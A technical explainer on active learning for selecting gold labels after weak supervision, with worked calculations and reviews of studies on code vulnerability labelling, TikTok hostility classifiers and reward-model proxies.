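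Zrnic and Candès state that their goal is statistical inference, not a good predictor. For an estimate, a gold label is useful wherever the weak label may be wrong, even on ambiguous functions from which the model can learn nothing. By contrast, if the supervisor consistently mislabels ordinary test functions, a handful of gold labels might teach the strong model that these functions are safe, but would be far too few to measure how many of them the supervisor mislabelled. The company therefore cannot use the √*r* rule and its savings to work out how much selection will improve the strong model.

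The weights do not transfer well either. Zrnic and Candès extend their estimate to regression models by minimising

(1/*N*) Σ [loss on weak labelᵢ + (loss on gold labelᵢ − loss on weak labelᵢ) ξᵢ/πᵢ]

Minimising this sum is a sound way to train logistic regression on both kinds of label, but it can fail for a large language model, which is flexible enough to memorise individual labels. If a function has a weight of 188 and a wrong weak label, its part of the sum is 188 times the gold loss minus 187 times the weak loss. By memorising the gold label with growing confidence, the model can increase the weak loss, and so lower the total, without limit while learning nothing about other functions. Kolossov and colleagues showed that even in simple models, unbiased weights can cancel the benefit of selection.

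The company can fine-tune on its gold labels without these weights and still use the weights to estimate how often the weak supervisor is wrong. For the estimate, it has to record every example's inclusion probability when it makes the selection, and it cannot just pick the 180 examples with the highest scores.

The company cannot use its training labels to measure the strong model's accuracy, because the model has already seen the answers. It could choose the validation examples with unequal probabilities, and with the 43% saving it would need only 34 labels instead of 60. But that would require reliable scores for the strong model's errors, and intervals based on so few labels may be too narrow. In Ma and Candès's protein experiment, at some budgets below about 500 labels, the 90% intervals from both active methods contained the true value less than 90% of the time. For 60 validation labels,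 a simple random sample is the safer choice.

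## Running the labelling in rounds

The company already has 60 random gold labels for validation and 60 from its trial. It could pick the other 180 functions all at once, but the experts' first few dozen answers would change which functions are worth labelling next. Most active learning therefore runs in rounds:

1. Draw a random reserve from the pool, buy gold labels for it, and never train on it.
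2. Buy a first batch of gold labels, also at random.
3. Fine-tune the weakly trained model on all the gold labels outside the reserve.
4. Choose a selection rule in light of the errors found so far.
5. Score the rest of the pool, select a batch and send it to the experts.
6. Return to the third step until the budget runs out or more labels stop being worth their price.

| Stage | Gold labels | How the company chooses them | Total so far |
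|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | 60 | at random | 60 |
| First batch | 60 | at random | 120 |
| Second batch | 60 | 48 by a selection rule, 12 at random | 180 |
| Third batch | 60 | 48 by a selection rule, 12 at random | 240 |
| Fourth batch | 60 | 48 by a selection rule, 12 at random | 300 |

The 12 random items in each later batch are meant to catch confident errors. They bring the total number of random items to 156, so only 144 of the 300 labelled items are chosen by the selection rule.

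### What a reserve of 60 can measure

If a model has accuracy *a*, the 95% margin of error on *n* random items is about

1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

For an accuracy of 80% and 60 items, the margin of error is 10.1 percentage points. A reserve of 120 would narrow the margin to 7.2 points but leave the company 60 fewer labels for training. A margin of two points would take about 1,540 labels, five times the whole budget.

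Comparing two models on the same items is more precise, because only the items that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference in their scores. If those make up 10% of the pool, the margin for the difference is 1.96 × √(0.1/60), or about 8 points. The company would need 960 reserve labels to reduce the margin to 2 points. It therefore can't tell from the reserve whether one batch of 60 improved the model, though it would notice if a batch made the model much worse.

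It is also safer for the company to decide in advance to keep the last model, unless its score drops sharply, than to pick whichever round scored best. If four models were equally accurate and each pair differed on 10% of items in this way, the highest-scoring one would on average look about three points more accurate than it was.

### Why the top of a ranking fills up with near-duplicates

Suppose the pool contains 40 functions generated from one template, and the model gives each a 50% chance of being vulnerable. Uncertainty sampling could put all 40 in a batch of 48, even though the first gold label might resolve the model's uncertainty about the other 39. *Batch Active Learning via Coordinated Matching* (2012) warned that taking the top-scoring examples often selects clusters of redundant neighbours.

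Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, trace the problem to the assumption, implicit in taking the top 48, that the ranking would stay the same after each new label. They tested this by training a network on 20 handwritten digits, then adding labels and rescoring. The more labels they added, the less the new ranking resembled the original, and the top-ranked items moved the most.

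Their remedy is to sample the batch at random, with better chances for higher scores. If *s* is an item's score and *r* its rank, they suggest three versions:

- *softmax*, with a chance proportional to exp(β*s*)
- *power*, with a chance proportional to *s*^β
- *soft-rank*, with a chance proportional to *r*^(−β), for scores whose order is more reliable than their size

The constant β sets how closely the sample follows the ranking. When the power version uses entropy as the score, an item at a probability of 0.5 is twice as likely to be picked as one at 0.9 if β is 1, and 21 times as likely if β is 4. In a pool of mostly clear items, a low β would make the sampling close to random.

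Random sampling by score took 0.2 seconds to choose a batch of 100 from a pool of 10,000 images. BADGE, which selects items whose gradients are both large and different from one another, took 82 seconds. BatchBALD, which calculates how much information a whole batch would give the model, took an hour and a half. On a digit dataset containing four copies of each image, random sampling by score beat both BADGE and selecting the top-scoring items, and it nearly matched BatchBALD. However, BADGE used the largest batches, which probably hurt its results.

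Sampling reduces the number of copies but doesn't remove them all. If each of the 40 template functions had a one in five chance of selection, about eight would still be in the batch. A stricter method groups the pool into clusters and takes one item from each. *A Lagrangian Duality Approach to Active Learning* (2022) tested this on photographs, adding copies of every image. Entropy sampling performed much worse with the copies because it selected them together, while the one-per-cluster method was less affected. When that method took several items per cluster, its results became similar to those of entropy sampling, so the clustering provided the protection, not the score.

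BADGE uses a third approach, *k-means++ seeding*. It picks items one at a time, each with a chance proportional to its squared distance from the nearest item already picked. If three candidates lie at distances of 0.1, 1 and 2, their chances are 0.2%, 20% and 80%, so a near-copy is almost never chosen. But *SIMILAR* (2021) points out that BADGE spreads items only within the current batch and may pick items similar to those labelled in earlier batches. The company can avoid this by measuring distances in the strong model's representation and counting every gold-labelled training item as already picked.

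The company can then check the batch for near-duplicates by computing the cosine between each pair of representations, where values near 1 indicate near-duplicates. *Diversity-Aware Batch-Mode Active Learning for Efficient Sampling in Data-Driven Constitutive Modeling* (2026) uses this check on load tests for a material model. For code, the company should also look at the model's predictions, since a function and its repaired version can be near-identical. If the model gives opposite answers for two such functions, both may be worth labelling.

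### How many rounds, and when to stop

Using more rounds gives more up-to-date scores and reveals mistakes earlier, but it also requires more training runs and more waiting. *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (2023) describes active learning as using computation in the hope of needing fewer labels.

How much the waiting matters depends on how long the labelling takes. Suppose the experts together label ten functions a day, and retraining and scoring take one day after each batch. Labelling the last 180 functions takes 18 days. Splitting them into three batches adds two days of waiting, which is tolerable, but batches of ten would add 17 days and nearly double the total time. If the experts could label all 180 in a day, even two days of waiting would triple the total time, and one round might be better.

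Experts can label the 48 selected items in each batch first and the 12 random ones while the model retrains, because the random items don't depend on the new model. The random labels arrive too late for that training run, but they can be used to test the new model before being added to the training data for the next run.

Some indirect evidence supports using several rounds. Kirsch and colleagues' rankings went out of date as labels came in. In the image experiments by Wu and colleagues, retraining after every ten labels may also have helped. In *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks*, Khanal, Dai and colleagues (2024) planned eight rounds of corrections by a simulated expert who was always right. On tissue images with 70% wrong labels, 300 corrections among 15,924 images were enough to match a model trained on correct labels, though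 that model's score varied widely (0.894 ± 0.12). The errors were random, which is the easier case. The study did not vary the number of rounds, so it does not show whether eight was better than two.

*How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning* (2023) describes the usual stopping condition as an exhausted budget or a target level of performance. A reserve of 60 is too small to show that the model has reached a target, unless the model exceeds it by a wide margin. The company can also look at how the model did on each new batch before training on it. If the 48 selected items had probabilities near 0.5, the model should get about 24 of them wrong. If it gets only seven wrong, about the same 15% as on random items, the selection rule is no longer finding the model's errors, and the company should try another rule or switch to random selection.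 If the model gets nearly everything right in both parts of the batch, the remaining money may be better spent elsewhere.

### Testing which kind of rule suits the budget

Typical examples tend to work better with small budgets, and unusual or uncertain ones with large budgets, but what counts as small depends on the task. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (Hacohen and Weinshall, 2023) introduces SelectAL, which tests whether a budget is small for a given task without buying more labels. It removes some of the existing labels and checks which removals harm the model's performance most.

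1. Take the gold-labelled training examples and hide their labels from the selection rules.
2. Let a low-budget rule pick about 5% of them. Hacohen and Weinshall use TypiClust, which picks typical examples.
3. Let a high-budget rule pick the same number. They use TypiClust in reverse, to find the least typical examples.
4. Pick the same number at random, and repeat this several times.
5. Remove each selection in turn, train a model on what remains, and measure its accuracy by cross-validation.
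6. See which removal lowers accuracy the most, and buy more examples of that kind.

Each selection contains equal numbers from every class, so that the test doesn't just measure the effect of losing a class. If removing random examples does the most damage, the next batch should be chosen at random.

The rules that pick examples for removal must not use the gold labels or a model trained on them. When Hacohen and Weinshall used BADGE to pick these examples, removing them did less harm than removing random ones at every budget. They suggest that a model assigns less value to an example it has already trained on. The rule that selects the next batch can use either the labels or the model, so they used ProbCover for small budgets and BADGE for large ones.

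The table shows the average accuracy of ten small image networks, in percent.

| Dataset and total labels | Random | ProbCover | BADGE | SelectAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 200 | 31.8 | 35.1 | 31.3 | 35.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8,000 | 76.0 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 30,000 | 87.2 | 87.1 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| ImageNet-50, 200 | 9.3 | 11.4 | 9.4 | 11.4 |
| ImageNet-50, 8,000 | 61.8 | 61.6 | 61.3 | 61.8 |
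| ImageNet-50, 30,000 | 79.8 | 77.7 | 80.8 | 80.8 |

SelectAL runs whichever rule it chooses, so its score always equals one of the other columns. The table therefore shows that it chose well, not that it adds accuracy of its own. The choice mattered at small and large budgets. On ImageNet-50, a set of photographs in 50 classes, ProbCover scored two points above random selection with 200 labels and two points below it with 30,000. At intermediate budgets, no rule clearly beat random selection. Over successive rounds, SelectAL always chose the low-budget rule first, then random selection, then the high-budget rule.

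The company would have to adapt the test. After the first batch it has 60 training labels, and 5% of those is three functions. Removing three would barely change the model, so the company could remove 20 instead. It should also compare the probabilities the models assign to the correct answers, which reveal smaller changes than accuracy does. Each run is short because only the second stage of training has to be repeated, so the company can average over many random seeds. But the reserve contains only 60 functions, so if the three results are close, the test gives no reason to prefer either kind of rule.

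### When labels cost different amounts

An expert might need one hour to label a self-contained function and four for one that depends on its callers, so the company should rank items by expected benefit per hour of expert time. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of being wrong on a four-hour function and a 30% chance on a one-hour function. Four hours of work would correct 0.5 errors on average if spent on one four-hour function and 1.2 if spent on four one-hour functions.

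This ranking can exclude every example from groups that take a long time to label. If nearly all caller-dependent flaws take four hours each, the trusted set may end up with none of them, so the company should reserve a minimum share of the hours for that group.

Price can also depend on the quality of the label. Olmin, Lindqvist and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Weak Supervision for Gaussian Processes*, choose both the example and the precision of its label, by maximising the information gained per unit of cost. When the model predicts a number with variance σ², and the label has a random error with variance *v*, the information is

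½ log((σ² + *v*)/*v*)

Compare a precise label (*v* = 0.01) with a noisy one (*v* = 0.1).

| Model's variance σ² | Information from the precise label | Information from the noisy label | Price below which the noisy label is better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.31 | 1.20 | 52% of the precise label's |
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 14% of the precise label's |

A noisy label greatly improves the model's estimate where that estimate is poor, but only a precise label is likely to improve an estimate that is already good. In a simulation by Olmin and colleagues, the method always bought the noisiest labels when these cost about 1% as much as precise ones, and mostly bought precise labels when the noisy ones cost about 63% as much. The formula assumes random errors, so it would overvalue a supervisor that marks all touched test code as vulnerable.

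Matsuo, Togashi and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-wise Supervision-level Optimization in Active Learning*, make a similar choice for image classifiers. The cheap label in their method, ISO, is correct but coarse, such as "sparrow" instead of "song sparrow". For each image and each kind of label, ISO calculates a value-to-cost ratio

*v* = *M* · *u*/*C*

where *C* is the price, *u* is how uncertain the model is about that label compared with the rest of the pool, from 0 to 1, and *M* is the accuracy that one more label of that kind should add.

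To estimate *M*, ISO splits the existing labels of one kind into five parts, adds them to the training set one part at a time, and gives the later improvements more weight. Suppose accuracy after each part is 10%, 16%, 20%, 22% and 23%. The improvements of 6, 4, 2 and 1 points get weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so their weighted average is 2.4 points. If each part has 200 labels, *M* is 0.012 points per label.

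Suppose the coarse label has an *M* of 0.008 and costs half as much as a full one. If the model assigns a high probability to "sparrow" but not to any one species, *u* might be 0.9 for the full label and 0.3 for the coarse one. The ratios are then 0.0108 and 0.0048, so the full label is better value. If the model doesn't assign a high probability to any family of birds, *u* might be 0.9 and 0.95, which gives ratios of 0.0108 and 0.0152, so the coarse label is better value. ISO then fills the batch using a version of k-means++ seeding, multiplying each item's representation by its ratio, until it has spent the round's budget.

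On CIFAR-100, ISO reached roughly 30% accuracy in three rounds of 1,000 units each, while ordinary active learning needed five, so ISO used 40% less of the budget. Some of this saving comes simply from having coarse labels available, since the ordinary methods used only full labels. ISO also required 1,000 fully labelled validation images to estimate *M*. Counting these would reduce the saving to 20% if the other methods could do without them.

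A comparison with fixed mixtures of coarse and full labels is more informative. When coarse labels cost half as much as full ones, the best fixed mixture devoted 40% of the budget to them. When they cost an eighth as much, the best share was 80%. ISO did well at each price without being given the best share in advance. Dropping the diversity step lowered accuracy, most clearly on CIFAR-100.

The company might use a quick review by a junior developer as its cheaper label, but it could not estimate *M* this way. Splitting 60 labels into five parts leaves 12 in each, and a reserve of 60 is too small to measure what 12 labels added. The company would do better to choose a fixed share of quick reviews and check how often experts overturn them.

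### When the experts disagree

Experts make more errors on selected functions, since functions that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. Experts who disagree on 5% of random functions might disagree on 25% of the selected ones, or 12 functions in a batch of 48.

Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, survey the usual assumptions of active learning: every example has one true label, the expert always gives it, and all labels cost the same. They object most to the first. Some disagreement among annotators is error, but some reflects reasonable differences in judgment, as with hate speech. A model that is 50% sure may then correctly reflect a split in human opinion, and entropy sampling would spend the budget on examples where the model's prediction needs no correction. Gruber and colleagues point to an alternative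 by Baumler and colleagues, which selects examples where the model's uncertainty differs most from the predicted disagreement among annotators.

Their survey is conceptual and doesn't test any of this. It only partly applies to security, because whether a function can be exploited usually has a definite answer. Still, two experts may disagree because one assumes that an attacker controls the length field and the other does not. A second label would not settle that, so the company has to write down which assumption to use and then correct the earlier labels to match.

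Second opinions do reduce plain mistakes, but they use up more of the labelling budget. If each expert is independently wrong 10% of the time, and a third expert decides whenever two disagree, the final error rate falls to 2.8%. Each function then takes 2.18 labels on average, so 180 labels cover 83 functions with about two errors, instead of 180 functions with 18. Few projects would make that trade for every item, so it matters which items get a second opinion.

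Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, propose one score for both kinds of purchase. For a function that already has labels, it is a weighted average of how strongly the model and each expert support the current best answer. Goh and Mueller add one more vote that treats all *K* answers as equally likely:

score = (*w*ₘ*p*ₘ + *w*ₐ/*K* + Σ*w*ⱼ*p*ⱼ) / (*w*ₘ + *w*ₐ + Σ*w*ⱼ)

Here *p*ₘ is the model's probability for the current best answer, and *p*ⱼ is the probability implied by expert *j*'s label. The weights *w*ₘ and *w*ⱼ reflect how reliable the model and the expert have been, and *w*ₐ is the average expert's weight. A new function has no expert terms. The next label goes to the function with the lowest score.

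Suppose all the weights are 1, experts usually agree 90% of the time, and the task has two answers.

| Function | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No label yet, model 70% sure | (0.7 + 0.5)/2 | 0.60 |
| One label, model 70% sure of the same answer | (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 | 0.70 |
| One label, model 70% sure of the opposite answer | (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 | 0.57 |

The third function gets a second opinion before the new one gets a first, while the second function waits.

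Goh and Mueller intend the score to lower the priority of examples that already have many conflicting labels, but this may not work in a yes/no task. With the same weights, a function on which six experts split evenly scores (0.7 + 0.5 + 2.7 + 0.3)/8, or 0.53, which puts it ahead of all three in the table. The company should therefore cap labels at three per function and leave any function still in dispute out of the training set.

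The method also needs a few functions labelled by two experts from the start, because it estimates each expert's reliability from their agreement with colleagues. As with weak labels, the predictions for each function have to come from copies of the model that did not train on it.

Goh and Mueller tested ActiveLab on small models, including a tree-based classifier that steers a robot from sensor readings. At every rate of simulated expert error, allowing repeat labels did at least as well as labelling only new examples, and they call repeats vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong. The version without repeats chose examples by entropy, so the different scoring method may explain part of the gap. If the company's experts get fewer than 20% of labels wrong, second opinions on a handful of functions per batch should be enough. These second opinions count against the budget, so they should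 replace some of the 48 selected items.

### Signs of trouble

Two failures in Khanal and colleagues' study would have been easy to miss in an overall accuracy figure. A common way to find wrong labels is to look for items with a high training loss, but rare classes also have high losses. On skin images, this method tended to flag correctly labelled examples of rare conditions as errors. With another method, adapted from Bernhardt and colleagues' work, accuracy stopped improving however many labels the expert corrected, because training kept relying on the examples initially classified as clean.

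The company can look for these and other faults after every batch.

| Sign | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree more or take longer on selected functions, but not on random ones | The rule is picking ambiguous functions | Cap repeat labels and skip the most uncertain items |
| Experts disagree more on random functions too | The instructions are unclear or an expert has become careless | Review the disputed cases together and revise the instructions |
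| A class or group is missing from the selected items | The rule mistakes it for noise, or the model is confident about it | Set aside labels for that group |
| The model is wrong with high confidence on several similar random items | It has learned a consistent mistake, perhaps from the weak supervisor | Send more of that group to the experts, whatever their scores |
| Many pairs in a batch have a cosine near 1 and the same prediction | Near-duplicates | Take one item per cluster |
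| The model still contradicts gold labels it has trained on | Training gives them too little weight or filters them out | Train on the gold labels last, and check that none are dropped |

One batch is weak evidence for most of these signs. A class that makes up 5% of the pool would be missing from 48 random items about 9% of the time, so its absence from a single selected batch may be chance. It would be missing from 144 random items only about once in 1,600 draws. If the class has not appeared among the selected items by the end of the fourth batch, the selection rule is almost certainly under-selecting it, but by then no labels are left to correct this. The company should act after the second absence, because random selection would miss the class in both batches less than 1% of the time.

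## Measuring how many gold labels selection saves

To find out whether a selection rule saved labels, a team has to train the same model on increasing numbers of gold labels, once with the rule and once with random selection. Plotting accuracy against the number of labels gives a *learning curve* for each method. Suppose the company's two curves look like this, with the first 60 training labels drawn at random in both cases.

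| Gold labels used for training | Random selection | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| 120 | 87.0% | 87.6% |
| 180 | 87.6% | 88.2% |
| 240 | 88.0% | 88.5% |

With 240 labels, the rule gives 0.5 points more accuracy than random selection. To measure the label saving, the company compares how many labels each method needs to reach the same accuracy. Random selection needs 240 labels to reach 88.0% and the rule needs about 160, so the rule saves about a third of the labels.

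### From an accuracy gain to a label saving

Over a limited range, error often falls roughly as a power of the number of labels, *n*^(−β). If a rule cuts the error by a fraction *c* at every *n*, then *m* selected labels match *n* random ones when (1 − *c*) · *m*^(−β) = *n*^(−β). This gives

label saving = 1 − *m*/*n* = 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/β)

If β is 0.3 and the rule cuts error by 5%, then *m*/*n* is 0.95^(3.33), or 0.84, so the rule saves about 16% of the gold labels. For a model with 12% error, that 5% cut is only 0.6 percentage points.

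The same cut in error saves 10% of the labels if β is 0.5 and 40% if β is 0.1. Savings look larger when β is small because extra labels then reduce error only slowly, so random selection needs many more of them to close a small gap.

### Why a saving at one accuracy level misleads

The saving depends on the accuracy level at which it is measured. In the table above, it is a third at 88.0% accuracy but only 19% at 87.0%. It can't be calculated at 88.5%, because random selection never reaches that accuracy. A saving reported as "up to" some figure usually comes from the most favourable level.

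Published curves also differ in shape. *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026) compares several rules on text, spoken letters and other data. On newsgroup posts, the gap between the rules grew as the budget increased. On spoken letters, the gap was widest in the early and middle rounds, and then the curves converged. Curves can also cross, as they did for the coverage rule that beat random selection by two points at 200 labels and lost by two points at 30,000.

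An error floor changes the result even more. Suppose the model has 12% error and could never get below 10%, however many labels it received. If the two points above the floor shrink as *n*^(−0.3), a rule that lowers error by 0.6 points saves 70% of the labels, compared with 16% if there were no floor. The accuracy gain is the same in both cases, and a team that has bought only 300 labels has no good way to tell where the floor is.

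Noise in the measured accuracy also makes the saving hard to estimate where the curve is flat. Between 180 and 240 labels, accuracy under random selection rises by 0.4 points, so an error of half a point changes the estimated saving by about 75 labels. A paper should therefore show both curves with error bars and report the accuracy gain at a fixed budget alongside any saving.

### What a fair test needs

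Both arms of the test must use the same weak labels, training method and number of gold labels. The comparison of Active WeaSuL with plain active learning did not meet this requirement, because only Active WeaSuL had the experts' rules.

*Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano, 2024) reports a similar contrast. Its system asks an expert to label examples and to approve or reject automatically extracted rules, such as "a message that asks for donations and contains a link is spam". With 10 questions to the expert, the system reached F1 scores that existing active learning methods could not match with 100. This is a good reason to show experts rules, since one approved rule labels many examples at once, but it is little evidence about how to choose examples.

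The test also needs many random seeds. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the team would need about 44 runs of each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.6-point gain, or fewer if it pairs runs that start from the same seed. Mallen and Belrose based their two-point gain on three seeds. The test set must also be large. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of items, it takes about 10,700 items to reduce the margin of error on their accuracy difference to 0.6 points.

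A team should choose its selection rule in advance or on validation labels that it has paid for, not on the test set. If it tries four rules on the test set that are no better than random selection, with five runs each, the best-scoring rule will on average look about 0.46 points better than it is. For a model with 12% error and β of 0.3, that difference would look like a label saving of 12%.

Those validation labels belong in the budget. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell reviewed 164 studies of machine learning on wildlife recordings and photographs in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026). They call a study of active learning "budget-complete" only if it counts the labels used to validate the model as well as those used to train it, and they found that studies almost never do this. Many studies also left out the random baseline or gave no results for individual classes. In the company's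 example, adding the 60 reserve labels to both arms raises the totals from 240 and 160 to 300 and 220, which reduces the saving from 33% to 27%.

Selection can save labels without saving expert time. Most studies simulate the expert by revealing labels from an already labelled dataset on request. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (Margatina and Aletras, 2023) argues that such simulations may understate how well selection works on real data. But McEwen and colleagues point out that simulations largely ignore the cost of annotation and that selection rules often pick ambiguous cases. If a rule saves 16% of the labels but the functions it selects take experts 25% longer to label, total expert time rises by 5%.

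The company cannot run a test like this on its own 300 labels. It could simulate one on the functions Zhang and Chen re-examined, by hiding the verified answers, labelling the functions with its own weak supervisor, and running both arms many times. Every function in that collection was once marked vulnerable, so the result might not fully apply to an ordinary pool.

### Four selection rules on TikTok comments

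Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, came closer to a fair test than most studies. They collected German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties and trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants. Cleaning left 277,902 comments, from which a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, picked out the 25,974 that discussed immigration.

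Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of these comments. For each comment, they answered whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed those groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. Three to six workers judged each of the 1,200 comments in the development and test sets, and one worker judged each of the other 3,800, which formed the training pool.

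The selection test started with 30 labels and added 50 in each of ten rounds, for a total of 530. It covered entropy sampling, BALD, core-set selection and BADGE, with ten seeds and four language models of 110 to 278 million parameters. The table gives the scores with human labels, averaged over the whole learning curve. The score is macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the two classes.

| Selection rule | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base | Mean |
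|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.658 | 0.642 | 0.643 | 0.645 | 0.647 |
| Entropy | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.659 | 0.638 | 0.658 |
| BALD | 0.658 | 0.649 | 0.652 | 0.616 | 0.644 |
| Core-set | 0.648 | 0.640 | 0.642 | 0.611 | 0.635 |
| BADGE | 0.663 | 0.645 | 0.655 | 0.656 | 0.655 |

Hakimi and colleagues conclude that no rule reliably beat random selection. Core-set selection did worse than random selection on all four models. Entropy sampling did best. When they repeated the test with labels from two language models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, it came first or tied for first in 10 of the 12 combinations of classifier and label source. Its lead averaged about 0.01, so there may be a small but real gain.

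The same results show that a label saving can vary widely. With human labels, the final score averaged 0.691 for 530 randomly chosen labels, 0.707 for 530 chosen by entropy, and 0.732 for all 3,800. If the score rises by the same amount each time the number of labels doubles, random selection would need about 1,140 labels to reach 0.707, so entropy sampling would save more than half of them. The same calculation gives a saving of 11% with GPT-5.2's labels and 22% with Qwen3.5's, although the selection rule was the same in all three tests.

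The pool may explain part of the result. GPT-5.2 found 5,651 hostile comments among the 25,974. If the filter missed none, these were 2% of the full collection, and 530 random comments from it would have contained about 11. Of the 5,000 comments that people labelled, 23% were hostile, so 530 random ones contained about 120. The filter had already found examples of the rare class, which is one of the main things a selection rule can do. Hakimi and colleagues warn that their finding may not hold for unfiltered pools.

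### Human labels against model labels at similar cost

The study also compared human labels with a much larger number of labels from GPT-5.2.

| Training labels | Cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 human, random | $44 | 0.695 | 0.677 | 0.690 | 0.702 |
| 530 human, chosen by entropy | $44 | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.704 |
| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
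| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |

GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool for $28 (rounded to $29 in the paper's text), plus about $6 for filtering. Three of the four models scored 0.048 to 0.068 higher when trained on its labels than when trained on 530 well-chosen human labels, which cost $44. The fourth, german-bert, scored about the same with either set.

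The price given for human labels is probably too high. It spreads the cost of the whole study evenly over 5,000 comments, although the 1,200 evaluation comments took more than half of the roughly 8,150 judgements. At the average price per judgement, 530 training labels would cost about $27. Even at that price, human labelling provides only a fiftieth as many labels as GPT-5.2 did for the same money.

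The comparison is weaker evidence against gold labels than it seems, because these human labels hardly count as gold. Each came from one crowdworker, and the workers agreed with one another only moderately. At 3,800 labels, GPT-5.2's labels were about as useful as the crowdworkers' or better. An expert who has run a function and watched it overflow has evidence that a second inexpensive opinion can't provide. The study also never trained a classifier on the model's labels first and then on human labels, as the company plans to do.

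Classifiers trained on the full set of GPT-5.2 labels made 11% to 30% of their errors with a confidence above 0.90, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. Uncertainty sampling after weak training would miss such high-confidence errors.

GPT-5.2 also consistently judged too many comments about border control to be hostile. It judged 82% of 51 such comments hostile, while people judged 33% hostile. The test set contained only about 11 such comments, so removing them changed the overall score by at most 0.004. A few gold labels could correct a mistake like this without visibly changing average accuracy, so a fair test has to report results for each group separately.

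Better instructions for the weak supervisor helped at least as much as selection did. GPT-5.2's agreement with the human majority fell from 84.4% to 77.3% when it was asked one question instead of two. With 3,800 labels, the two-question version raised the classifiers' scores by 0.018 to 0.050. Entropy sampling improved on random human labels by 0.002 to 0.026.

Refai, Dalaq and colleagues (2025), in *From Human Annotation to Automation*, also found that language models could replace human annotators in active learning for classifying sentiment in Arabic text. On one dataset, a small network trained with 650 labels from DeepSeek reached 82% accuracy, the same accuracy it reached with human labels.

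### Choosing which answers to score for a reward model

In *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) used gold labels to build a weak supervisor. They wanted to improve a chatbot based on the language model Llama 2 7B without paying for expert judgments of all its answers. A GPT model served as the expert.

1. Fine-tune the chatbot on about 3,000 example conversations, and have it write four answers to each of 16,800 prompts.
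2. Select some of the answers and have the expert score them from 0 to 5.
3. Train a second copy of Llama 2 7B, the *proxy*, to give such scores.
4. Let the proxy score the remaining answers, and pair the best and worst answer to each prompt.
5. Train the chatbot to prefer the better answer in each pair.

In the second step, the team compared random selection with two versions of core-set selection. One measured similarity using only the prompts, while the other also used the answer and the scoring instructions. The table shows how many percentage points the chatbot gained on AlpacaEval 2, which tests the quality of its replies, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions asked with five worked examples in the prompt.

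| Gold labels | AlpacaEval 2, random | AlpacaEval 2, coverage (prompt / prompt and answer) | MMLU, random | MMLU, coverage (prompt / prompt and answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.54 | −0.83 | −0.90 / −0.04 |
| 1,200 | 1.42 | 0.85 / 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.79 / 1.02 |
| 1,700 | 1.18 | 1.33 / 1.24 | 1.00 | 1.26 / 1.38 |
| 4,800 | 0.86 | 0.82 / 0.73 | 1.20 | 1.54 / 1.54 |

Each figure is an average of nine runs, with standard deviations between 0.14 and 0.77 points. The nine runs started from only three fine-tuned chatbots, so they were not fully independent. Most of the gaps between coverage and random selection are smaller than one standard deviation. Including a third benchmark, MMLU without worked examples, coverage scored higher than random selection in 15 of 24 comparisons, lower in 8 and the same in one. Its most consistent advantage was on MMLU with worked examples, where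 it led by 0.17 to 0.40 points at budgets of 1,200 or more.

On MMLU, 1,700 labels chosen by the prompt-and-answer version did better than 4,800 random ones, which would be a saving of at least 65%. On AlpacaEval 2, neither coverage rule at any budget matched the result of random selection with 1,200 labels, so there was no saving. Chen and colleagues suggest that a proxy trained on too many labels can make the chatbot worse, because the chatbot fits the proxy's preferences too closely. When extra labels can do harm, a learning curve does not show how many labels a given accuracy requires.

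How the team used the labels mattered more than which answers it chose. With a budget of 1,700 labels, training a proxy and using it to label about 15,000 pairs gained more than one point on both benchmarks in the table. Using the expert's scores directly to form pairs gained less than 0.1 points. The budget included the validation labels, which few studies include in theirs.

### Do the old doubts still hold?

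*When does Active Learning Work?* (2014) already noted that several studies had found random selection surprisingly difficult to beat, and that results for both active learning and random selection often varied so much that the two were hard to compare.

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, found that the benefits of active learning for some models and subjects did not carry over reliably to others. A company can't try several selection rules and keep the best, since it would have to pay for the labels each time. Lowell et al. also found that new models trained on data selected with an earlier model did not consistently beat models trained on random data. Gold labels usually outlast the model used to select them, so this is a drawback of selection for a company that expects to replace its strong model within a year.

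Hakimi and colleagues write that active learning often fails to beat random selection and that the make-up of the pool is often the cause. They cite Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), who worked on text and images together, and Snijders and colleagues (2023).

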